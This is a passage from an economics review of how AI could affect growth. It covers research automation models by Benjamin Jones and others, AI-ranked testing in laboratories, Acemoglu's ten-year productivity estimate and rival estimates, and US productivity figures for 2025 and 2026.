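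They also give reasons to expect higher returns from machine researchers than from people. Extra computing power can go into larger, better-connected systems instead of more separate minds. Firms can copy their best AI researcher, whereas hiring more people tends to lower average ability. One estimate that removes this decline in ability puts r at about 0.6, nearly double the usual figure but still below one. But research may need information that only real economic activity generates. Virtual researchers would then have to wait for factories, hospitals and customers to produce it.

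Some theories imply a tighter limit on growth. If experiments must be run in sequence, growth may have a ceiling even with unlimited research effort. In many Schumpeterian models, capital is already the only research input, yet growth does not explode because firms would not invest in innovations that rivals would immediately replace. This is a better argument that business stealing limits growth than the one in the appendix to Aghion and colleagues, because it does not depend on human researchers quitting.

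For production, the review drops the assumption that tasks become automated at a rate set outside the model and instead lets firms decide when to automate. Suppose engineers can build a robot that does everything a worker does, but at a very high price. Firms ignore it while wages are low. As capital accumulates, wages rise, and eventually the robot becomes worth building. If equipment earns a third of income and a robot costs $2 million, firms start buying robots once capital per worker passes $1 million. On this account, full automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI, as long as such a robot can be built at some price and growth continues.

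Natural resources could slow growth once production is automated. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. With a fixed supply of land, σ = 1 and land's share at 5 percent, automating production would raise capital's share from about 33 to 95 percent. The growth multiplier 1/(1 − capital's share) would rise from 1.5 to 20. If technology improved 1.2 percent a year, annual growth would rise from 1.8 to 24 percent and stay there. If machines also did research, growth could still explode. A resource with no good substitute would be a harder limit, but the energy limit at least looks distant, because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

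Benzell mainly criticizes Aghion and colleagues for assuming that people always save the same fraction of income. In some of his own models, automation moves income from young workers, who save, to retired owners of capital, who spend. Investment can fall so far that future output is lower than it would have been without automation. Trammell and Korinek reply that in a fully automated economy with improving technology, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Their reply covers complete automation, where returns on investment become enormous, so Benzell's concern may still apply before automation is complete.

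### Restrepo on work that growth does not need

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. It separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not require. Energy supply might be a bottleneck, for example, and live theatre might be supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, so any tasks people keep are supplementary.

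In Aghion and colleagues' balanced case, the last human tasks are essential, so they limit growth and workers keep about two-thirds of income. In Restrepo's model, people can also keep some tasks indefinitely, but growth does not depend on those tasks. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, and it grows with the supply of computing power. A worker earns what it would cost to have computers do the same work. If computers did the work of 10 billion people and 100 million people still worked at the same productivity, labour would receive about 1 percent of income. Labour's share can shrink without wages falling, because added computing power raises total output.

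The number of tasks people still perform is therefore a poor guide to whether human work holds back growth. A better test is whether output would rise much if that work became more plentiful.

Official statistics might not show the acceleration clearly either. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that measured growth can slow even while an economy's capacity to produce accelerates. GDP growth is another average weighted by spending, like the one behind the cost disease. If people move most of their spending to new goods whose quantities grow slowly, the average can fall even while factories produce the old goods faster than before.

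## Benjamin Jones and the search models: when only part of research is automated

Most laboratories automate only some of their research tasks. AI may write the code, summarize the literature and rank candidate molecules while people still run the experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster such a laboratory would progress on a fixed budget. His model has a similar task structure to the one he published with Aghion and Charles Jones, but it leaves out the feedback from growth to investment, so it can describe a cancer programme or a software team as well as a whole economy.

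### Tasks, budgets and cost shares

A research team wants to improve some outcome, such as survival with a particular cancer or the efficiency of a solar cell. Progress depends on many tasks, which combine in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction f of them. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and AI, and each can be far better than a person at its task. The team takes wages and machine prices as given and divides its budget to make as much progress as possible.

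The team uses a machine for a task only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work. If the two cost the same, machines' share of spending, s, equals their share of tasks, f. When σ is below one, s is smaller if machines are cheaper, so s can never exceed f.

Jones states his results in terms of s because it appears in research accounts, while the productivity of each machine does not. If machines get one percent better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by s percent. For larger changes, let m be the factor by which machines improve, and h the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

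1 / [h(1−s) + s × (1−h(1−f))/f × m^(−(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

The first term in the brackets is the weight of the remaining human tasks. The second is the weight of machine tasks, which grows as machines take on more tasks and shrinks as machines improve. If m is unlimited, the second term disappears and human tasks alone set the limit. If people also keep all their tasks (h = 1), the formula reduces to the earlier one for the value of free tasks, in the version where resources move to the remaining work.

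### A worked example

Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD data, so Benjamin Jones sets s at one-third. In his main example, σ is 0.5 and machines do half of all tasks. The sum in brackets then starts at 1, with 2/3 from human tasks and 1/3 from machine tasks, and the exponent outside the brackets is 2.

If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the machine term vanishes, the expression in brackets falls to 2/3, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3)² = 2.25. Even this overstates AI's effect, because much non-wage spending pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the expression falls to 5/6 and the factor is 1.44.

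Now suppose AI also does 90 percent of the human tasks. The human term shrinks from 2/3 to 1/15, and progress can speed up by up to 225-fold. If AI does only a quarter of them, progress can speed up at most 4-fold. The table applies the formula to intermediate cases.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | Machines 10 times better | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
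| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. In this example, that is impossible, however good the machines are, until they take over about 53 percent of human tasks. At 60 percent, they must become about 116 times better; at 80 percent, they must become only 11 times better. He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described in 2024. The geniuses could not speed up progress tenfold unless they could do at least half of the human tasks.

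### How far the example carries

The factor of 2.25 applies only if the team can spend its savings on more researchers at the same wage. One laboratory can do that, but a country cannot quickly train more chemists. With a fixed number of researchers, making all machine tasks free speeds up progress only 1.5-fold. Benjamin Jones defends the assumption of fixed wages and prices on the grounds that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. This is reasonable for buildings and computers, but less so for specialists who work mainly in research.

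These factors also describe only the initial acceleration. If the returns to research r are 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy, a permanent 2.25-fold rise in effective research eventually leaves technology about 30 percent above its old path. Jones points out that growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 would still have enormous effects. Over 150 years it would multiply living standards by about 47 instead of 15. But with φ below one, sustaining the faster rate would require AI to keep improving or spreading to more tasks.

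The result is sensitive to σ. At σ = 2/3, infinitely good machines would need to take over only 30 percent of human tasks for a tenfold acceleration. Jones bases his value of 0.5 on a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the median field had a σ of about 0.5. The study measured how the abilities of different team members combine. That is useful evidence about weak links in research, but the abilities of a chemist and a chemistry program could combine differently.

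Jones also applies the earlier point about computing to research, noting that vastly faster calculation has not sped up economics or physics by a similar amount. This is good evidence against a σ above one, but it can't distinguish between values below one. If calculation had originally taken 5 percent of research budgets, making it free would have raised progress by 11 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 29 percent at σ = 0.8. Either gain would be hard to see in the history of a science.

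The share of research that AI can automate should differ widely between fields. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is cognitive, so AI could take over most of it, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments. Jones suggests measuring f field by field with tests like PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded steps. In 2025 the best AI system completed 21 percent of the replication work. Such scores can mislead because an ordinary average treats steps as perfect substitutes, when a system that gets 90 percent of them right may still produce no working result.

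Faster progress in a few fields also has a limited effect on the whole economy, because the cost disease gives more weight to industries that improve slowly. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", one within each research project and another across the economy.

### Computing as a research input

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated σ and computing's cost share in a field that already relied on AI methods. They studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, with results on two standard tests, one for classifying pictures and one for locating objects in them. For each model, they estimated how much computing power its developers used and how much it improved on the baseline models of the time.

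Researcher quality was harder to measure. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to compress the authors' track records into a single number that predicts citations and journal rank. This number explained more than half of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. It may miss abilities that citations do not reflect.

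They then fitted an idea production function with separate exponents for computing, β, and human capital, γ. In the combined data from both tests, one percent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and one percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. If σ is one and teams spend efficiently, computing's share of costs is β/(β+γ). This share is 34 to 37 percent for the combined data, and 29 to 44 percent across all the versions they estimated. By comparison, equipment typically accounts for 3 to 20 percent of research spending in US academic science and engineering.

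A larger role for capital could raise long-run growth because the supply of computers can grow with the economy, while the supply of researchers grows only with the population. In Besiroglu and colleagues' growth model,

growth of A = (β+γ)/(1−φ−β) × population growth

They set φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, based on earlier studies, and choose β to match computing's estimated cost share. With 1 percent population growth, raising capital's share of research costs from 10 percent to 34–37 percent lifts productivity growth from about 1 percent a year to 2.1–2.4 percent. US productivity growth averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1948 and 2021, so they conclude that widespread use of deep learning in research could nearly double that rate.

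That conclusion is too optimistic on their own estimates. It assumes that computing becomes more important while researchers stay equally important, but γ was 0.28 to 0.30 in the vision data, not 0.4. With the estimated exponents for both inputs, the same formula gives growth of only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The assumed φ is also optimistic. If 1−φ were 1.4 instead of 0.5, which puts r near 0.32, even their preferred method would raise growth only from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

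Their estimates of σ cluster around one, which would remove the ceiling in Benjamin Jones's model because enough computing could make up for any shortage of researchers. But the estimates rely on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to one. Computer vision is also an unusually favourable case. Experiments there consist of training and scoring a program, so extra computing helps with testing ideas as well as generating them. In biology or materials science, a computer can propose a thousand candidates, but somebody still has to make and test them.

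### Recombinant growth

The economist Martin Weitzman put this problem at the centre of his 1998 model of recombinant growth, in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats his example of Thomas Edison, who combined the electric light with the idea of a gas distribution network to get domestic electric lighting.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. But turning a pair into something useful takes money and labour, which can grow only as fast as the economy. Weitzman concluded that growth in the long run depends on the capacity to develop promising combinations, because there are always more of them than anyone can try.

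Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, add a way to choose among combinations. With 30 chemical building blocks, each of which a molecule can include or leave out, there are about a billion possible molecules. A laboratory testing a thousand a day would need nearly 3,000 years to try them all. It therefore ranks them by their predicted chance of success and tests from the top. If G of N candidates would work, the candidate in place z has a predicted chance of

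p(z) = 1 / [1 + ((N−G)/G) × e^(b(z−G−1))]

where b is the accuracy of the predictions. At b = 0, every candidate has the same chance, G/N, and the ranking is useless. As b rises, the chances near the top of the list go up and those further down fall. A perfect ranking puts all G successes first. The predictions could come from theory, intuition or AI, and the model treats AI as an increase in b.

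### Why testing becomes scarce

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year and one in ten succeeds, so it makes ten discoveries. More candidates of the same quality would not change that. If AI instead ranks the candidates better, so that three in ten tests succeed, discoveries rise to 30. An extra test would then yield 0.3 discoveries on average, up from 0.1.

Better ranking thus gets more out of the laboratory's capacity and makes expanding that capacity more valuable. Without more tests, the gain can't exceed one divided by the original success rate. Here the limit is tenfold, because a perfect ranking would make all 100 tests succeed. In a field where half of tests already succeed, perfect prediction could at most double the number of discoveries.

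A project's goal determines whether it needs more or fewer tests. Suppose a test costs 10 percent of what a success is worth. Under the old ranking, the best candidates have success chances of 30, 20 and 12 percent, and the rest are below 10. AI raises the chances at the top of the list to 80, 40, 30, 20 and 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but Agrawal and colleagues analyse the same three cases.

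| Goal | Tests with old ranking | Tests with AI ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every success worth the cost | 3 | 5 | Expected successes rise from 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Find one success, testing all at once | 2 | 1 | Chance of success rises from 44 to 80 percent |
| Find one success, testing one at a time | 2.3 on average | 1.5 on average | Chance of success rises from 51 to 94 percent |

In the first row, each success has its own value, like drugs that suit different patients. The laboratory tests every candidate with at least a 10 percent chance of success, and more candidates meet that threshold with AI. In the second row, one success is enough. A second test under the AI ranking would matter only if the first failed, which happens 20 percent of the time, and it would then succeed 40 percent of the time. It therefore has an 8 percent chance of being useful, below the 10 percent needed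 to justify its cost.

In the third row, the laboratory stops as soon as something works. With the old ranking, it always runs the first test, runs the second 70 percent of the time and the third 56 percent, for an average of 2.3 tests per project. The AI ranking cuts that average by 35 percent, so the same equipment can serve about 54 percent more projects. But if AI also makes ideas easier to generate, and researchers start more than 54 percent more projects as a result, the queue for tests grows despite the better ranking.

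Expensive tests can also reduce the value of AI. In the first row, AI raises the expected value of successes, minus the cost of tests, by 1.0 times the value of a success. If each test cost 35 percent of the value of a success instead of 10 percent, the gain would be only 0.5, because only the two best candidates would be worth testing. When one success is enough, more expensive tests can instead make AI more valuable, because its ranking saves more money with each failed test it avoids.

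Many projects run a cheap screen before the final test, and the screen's accuracy also affects which candidates are worth pursuing. Suppose the screen costs 2 percent of the value of a success, the final test costs 30 percent, and the laboratory drops any candidate that fails the screen. If the screen is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction, candidates with at least a 7.6 percent chance of success are worth screening. If it is wrong 30 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 19 percent. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using AI at this stage as well, for example to predict whether a drug is toxic, and eventually using it to replace some screens.

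### Speed, long shots and reliable predictions

Testing one candidate at a time requires the fewest tests, but it works well only when each test is quick. Five one-week tests take at most five weeks. If each test takes four years, as a sequence of clinical trials might, the developer will probably test several candidates at once and accept that some tests will turn out to be unnecessary.

Better predictions and faster testing each make the other more worthwhile. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, find that this can lead to two stable ways of organizing research, running slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. A laboratory that improves only its predictions or only its testing speed may see little benefit. This is an argument for "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses an experiment, a robot runs it and the result improves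 the next prediction. The Canadian government awarded one of its largest research grants to such a project in April 2023.

Sequential testing also favours long shots. Suppose one candidate has a 50 percent chance of earning $10 million, another has a 5 percent chance of earning $100 million, and each test costs $1 million. Both have an expected value of $5 million before costs, but the laboratory should test the long shot first. If the long shot fails, the safer candidate is still available. Starting with the safer candidate would often mean paying for both tests, because even if it succeeded, the chance at $100 million would be worth the cost of a second test.

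All of this depends on the predicted chances of success being roughly right. Laboratories seldom publish failed experiments, so an AI trained on the literature sees too few of the failures it needs to learn from. It is therefore sometimes best to test an unpromising candidate in a poorly explored area, because the result will improve later rankings. Language models may have a further weakness. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in those papers. They found that the models seldom rejected an idea. A model that approves almost everything adds candidates to the list but doesn't help researchers decide which to test.

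### Competition and the choice of ideas

In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, the limit comes from rivals, and testing capacity is not scarce. Firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn more profit. AI performs a share of research tasks and makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones. The model sets σ between research tasks at one, so the remaining human tasks impose no ceiling.

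As in other Schumpeterian models, faster innovation by rivals makes each monopoly less valuable. A monopoly that earns $1 million a year is worth $10 million if the discount rate and the annual chance of replacement are both 5 percent. If AI raises the chance of replacement to 20 percent, the value drops to $4 million. The effect is larger for distant combinations because they open up more opportunities for competitors.

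In the main simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80 percent of research tasks, then shift back towards safer ones. Even then, knowledge growth continues to speed up because innovations arrive more often. With other parameter values, the shift starts at about 25 percent, and growth begins to slow at about 70 percent.

These parameters are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The retreat also depends on the assumption that distant combinations create more opportunities for rivals. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to combine more distant ideas. The conclusion that firms aim too low is less sensitive to the exact numbers. As long as each innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 percent, society would gain if firms were somewhat more ambitious, because firms ignore the benefits their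 discoveries bring to others.

Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research, though it does not isolate competition as the cause. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of papers published between 1980 and 2025. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a study that found that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

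### How to tell whether testing is the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, mentions a "new validation bottleneck" in its subtitle. One way to look for such a bottleneck is to ask scientists whether their backlogs of untested hypotheses have grown.

In the search models, the queue for tests can grow when hypotheses are easy to generate. Good ranking can shorten it by removing weak candidates before anyone tests them. Scientists are well placed to notice whether they have more ideas than they can test.

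Research can speed up even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a scientist used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test them all, and now thinks of 30 and tests 15. The backlog grows by 15 a year even though the scientist runs 50 percent more tests. If the new hypotheses are as good as the old ones, discoveries also rise by 50 percent. If most of them are poor, the backlog contains little worth testing, and more laboratory capacity would waste money.

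Such answers also depend on people's judgment of what AI changed. A backlog might have grown because a grant ended or a technician left. Without a comparison group of similar scientists who did not use AI, the answers cannot separate such causes from the effect of AI. They also cannot show how much an extra test would be worth, which determines whether testing is the bottleneck. Laboratory records could show this more directly. If AI has made testing the scarce input, waiting times for equipment or the price of outside testing should rise, and extra testing capacity should produce more discoveries than it did before.

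## Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it: adding up cost savings

Benjamin Jones's laboratory model depends on the share of a budget that goes to machines. The same reasoning works for a whole economy if one multiplies the saving on each activity by that activity's share of spending and adds up the results. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The paper first circulated in April 2024, and its inputs reflect AI's capabilities and costs at about that time. Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula, and some of their results are ten times as high.

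### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an activity accounts for a fraction s of the economy and becomes slightly more productive, then

growth of TFP = s × productivity gain in the activity

Suppose trucking takes 5 percent of all spending and now needs 10 percent fewer resources per delivery. The economy can produce what it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources, or about 0.5 percent more with the same resources. In a competitive market, firms have already put workers and machines where they add the most, so moving a few of them, for instance to ship more and store less, adds almost nothing to this gain. For small changes, the formula therefore doesn't include the elasticity of substitution σ.

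When industries sell to one another, s is an industry's total sales divided by GDP. These weights add up to more than one, because cheaper steel also lowers the cost of cars. The theorem fails if spending poorly reflects what an activity is worth, as when a monopolist charges far more than its costs or when other people benefit without paying. It also fails for large changes, because they change s.

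### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out Acemoglu's calculation as a product of four factors.

The first is exposure. Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in a US government database of occupations, counting a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. Exposed tasks make up 19.9 percent of GDP. The second factor is the fraction of those tasks where using AI will pay within ten years. It comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that AI would be worth its cost to US firms in only 23 percent of vision tasks. The third is the saving in labour costs, 27 percent. This is the average of a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer service workers. The last factor is labour's share of costs in exposed tasks, 0.57, since the saving applies only to labour.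 Together they give:

0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, the share of GDP in tasks that AI changes

0.27 × 0.57 = 0.154, the saving on those tasks

0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71 percent

That result comes from the April 2024 draft. With the other factors unchanged, the later figure of 0.66 percent corresponds to a labour share of about 0.53. Either way, the gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned against reading 0.71 percent as an annual figure, and added that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible.

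The draft also gave a lower estimate, below 0.55 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Output should rise somewhat more than TFP, as in Zeira's model. If capital earns 35 percent of income, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent eventually raises output per worker by about 1 percent.

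### Where the higher estimates come from

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the labour share of 0.57 but change the other three factors:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

The resulting gain is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Exposure is three times Acemoglu's figure, the profitable fraction is roughly double his, and the saving is 50 percent larger. Exposure accounts for about half of the proportional gap between the two estimates. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and the other inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain would be only 2.3 percent.

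Exposure is also Aghion and Bunel's weakest input. Their 60 percent figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rates occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. Lawyers rely heavily on reading and writing, but that does not mean AI can speed up most of their work. Aghion and Bunel note that the study gives a share of tasks and not of GDP. In a task-based study, Gmyrek and colleagues estimate exposure in advanced countries at 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure.

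Their case for a larger profitable fraction is better. Using 23 percent for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper in that time. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs fell by about 22 percent a year, the rate another study found for computing, AI would be profitable in around half of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would be profitable in about 80 percent. These figures are for computer vision, which often needs cameras and a custom-built system, so they may be low for language models that a firm can rent by the month.

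Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8 percent faster to the evidence on cost savings, and they use a later figure of 25 percent for the customer service workers. Their lowest inputs combined add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and their highest add 1.24. The published evidence of 2024 was therefore consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a doubling of US TFP growth.

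In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief split the calculation by industry. They estimated that over ten years AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour. The labour productivity figure is higher because it includes the effect of the extra capital that firms buy.

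Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extend the work to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiply a 30 percent gain in performance by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. Their adoption scenarios assume that AI spreads as slowly as electricity, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. For the United States, projected adoption ranges from 30 to about 60 percent, and the boost to labour productivity growth ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

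The table compares the inputs. The OECD exposure figures are approximate because they are inferred from the published results, assuming that capital earns 35 percent of income and that adoption starts from zero.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | OECD, slow US case | OECD, fast US case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | about 29% | about 47% |
| Fraction of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
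| Saving or gain | 27% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Fraction of costs it applies to | 57% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

In the slow case, the OECD team's result is nearly four times Acemoglu's, and the largest reason is the difference in the fourth row. Filippucci and colleagues argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office, so the saving applies to capital as well as labour. This is reasonable for desk work but less so for a chemical plant, where the equipment runs just as long even if the engineers write their reports faster. In the fast case, exposure and adoption matter more, and each multiplies the result by about two and a half.

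Countries gain different amounts from AI partly because their mix of industries differs. Between 50 and 80 percent of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, software and professional services, against roughly 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15 percent of Japan's or Italy's, so Italy and Japan gain 0.2 to 0.8 points a year. Trade changes this ranking somewhat, since a country that buys software or consulting from abroad can benefit when foreign suppliers become cheaper. With trade included, *AI meets trade* (2026) estimates that real income per person rises by 0.1 to 0.95 points a year across the OECD and G20 countries.

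### How the 2024 inputs have aged

The exposure ratings refer to language models as of 2023. The OECD team's higher exposure figures allow for extra software around those models, but not for better models.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) provides more direct evidence on the saving. It reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in leading models cut the time needed by a further 8 percent. If that continued for ten years, starting from Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent, the saving would reach 68 percent. Changing only this input raises the ten-year TFP gain from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. The gain is still small because the formula applies the saving to less than 5 percent of GDP.

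*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* itself arrives at 19.9 percent over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a calculation of this type. Even if AI eliminated all labour costs in every exposed task, Acemoglu's exposure and labour share would give 0.199 × 0.57, or 11 percent. A higher result requires either a broader measure of exposure or treating productivity gains as cost savings, even though only productivity gains can exceed 100 percent.

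Adoption is probably the most outdated input. In the OECD projections, adoption in the United States passes 23 percent by 2034 even if the technology spreads as slowly as electricity did. Counting more work as exposed does not always produce a high forecast. The Penn Wharton budget group counts 40 percent of labour income as exposed but forecasts a gain of only 0.15 points a year, according to a table in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (tecunningham, 2025). The same table includes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of just under 1.5 points a year for labour productivity, but that applies to the ten years after adoption becomes widespread.

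### When the gains are large

Hulten's formula uses today's cost shares. If AI makes an activity much cheaper, its share changes along the way, and David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out in 2019 how to correct for this. Let a be the logarithm of the factor by which productivity in the activity rises. To second order,

growth of TFP ≈ s × a + ½ × (change in s per unit of a) × a²

The first term is Hulten's. The second depends on what happens to the activity's share of spending as it gets cheaper. In a CES economy where workers and machines can move freely between activities, the change in s per unit of a is (σ−1) × s × (1−s), so

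growth of TFP ≈ s × a − ½ × (1−σ) × s × (1−s) × a²

If σ is below one, the correction is negative because the activity's share of spending shrinks as the activity gets cheaper, an effect known as the cost disease. The table shows the case of an activity that accounts for 20 percent of spending, with σ = 0.5.

| Productivity in the activity | Output gain, Hulten | With the correction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
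| 1.1 times | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 times | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 times | 58% | 28% | 34% |
| 100 times | 151% | 8% | 49% |

Hulten's formula slightly overstates the benefit of doubling productivity, and it overstates the benefit of a tenfold gain by more than two-thirds. For a hundredfold gain, even the corrected formula fails, and only the full CES function is useful. The exact gain can never exceed 56 percent, however productive the activity becomes. If σ were 2 instead, the correction would be positive, and a tenfold improvement would raise output by 180 percent.

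Complementarity makes losses larger than Hulten's formula predicts, because an essential input's share of spending rises when it becomes scarce. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for this almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also calculated that the shift in spending towards industries with slow productivity growth reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

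Complementarity has almost nothing to do with why Acemoglu's forecast is so low. At σ = 0.5, correcting for it changes his result by about 0.03 percentage points over the decade. The OECD team does model the effect. According to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, growth rises by up to 3 points a year in knowledge-intensive services and much less in manual industries, and the team combines these gains in a model that builds on Baqaee and Farhi's. If a quarter of the economy gains 30 percent over ten years and the rest gains 6 percent, the average gain is 12 percent. Correcting for complementarity at σ = 0.5 lowers that average by less than 0.3 points, or by about 0.5 if workers and machines cannot move between industries.

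The forecasts therefore differ because they assume different levels of exposure, adoption and savings. Weak links matter only if gains are far larger than any of these forecasts assume, as they would be if machines could do nearly all cognitive work. Growth accounting of the past largely avoids the problem because statisticians update the cost shares every year. Jones and Tonetti extend this approach to automation since 1950.

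### New products and faster research

A task that does not exist yet has a cost share of zero, so adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out the value of new products. Past technologies suggest that this omission can be large. Much of electricity's benefit came from redesigning factories around small motors, about thirty years after the technology was invented, and a list of the tasks in a steam-powered factory would not have included that redesign. Acemoglu considers new tasks separately and warns that some, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, could add to GDP while making people worse off.

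Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate on earlier technologies instead of a list of tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, during electrification. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of computers and the internet after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This estimate includes gains from new products and reorganization, but it also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those years. Both accelerations were temporary. US growth fell to 1 percent a year after 2007, which Aghion and Bunel partly blame on a few dominant technology firms that discouraged new competitors. They expect the risk to be greater with AI because those firms already control much of the data and computing power.

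Estimates from business investment fall in a similar range. In a talk announced in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the economist Jonathan Haskel uses spending on software, data and related research to project that AI will raise annual labour productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

Faster research is a more serious omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important channels. It adds that a larger role for computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. Besiroglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about computing, but their estimates only partly support it. The general objection is right, and the idea production function can be used to gauge roughly how much Acemoglu's estimate leaves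 out.

Research is about 3 percent of the economy. If AI doubled its productivity, Hulten's formula would give a gain of 2 percent. But this understates the gain, because firms pay for research according to what they can earn from it, and since ideas are nonrival, most of the benefit goes to others. With returns to research r at 0.32 and initial TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, permanently doubling effective research effort would leave technology 7 to 9 percent above its old path after ten years, depending on λ, and about 25 percent above it eventually. The ten-year figure is as large as the highest estimates for all other tasks combined. It assumes that research effort doubles at once and that firms use each idea immediately, so it is closer to an upper limit for this case than to a forecast. Aghion and Bunel leave research out of their estimate too.

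### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, US labour productivity was growing faster than in the 2010s, but TFP showed little sign of an AI boom. The annual figures below cover private business outside farming and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity, percent a year | TFP, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
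| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its 2025 TFP figure to 0.9 percent, according to its *Productivity* page. The revision is about as large as the whole annual effect Acemoglu predicted, so these statistics could not confirm or refute his forecast even if nothing else in the economy changed.

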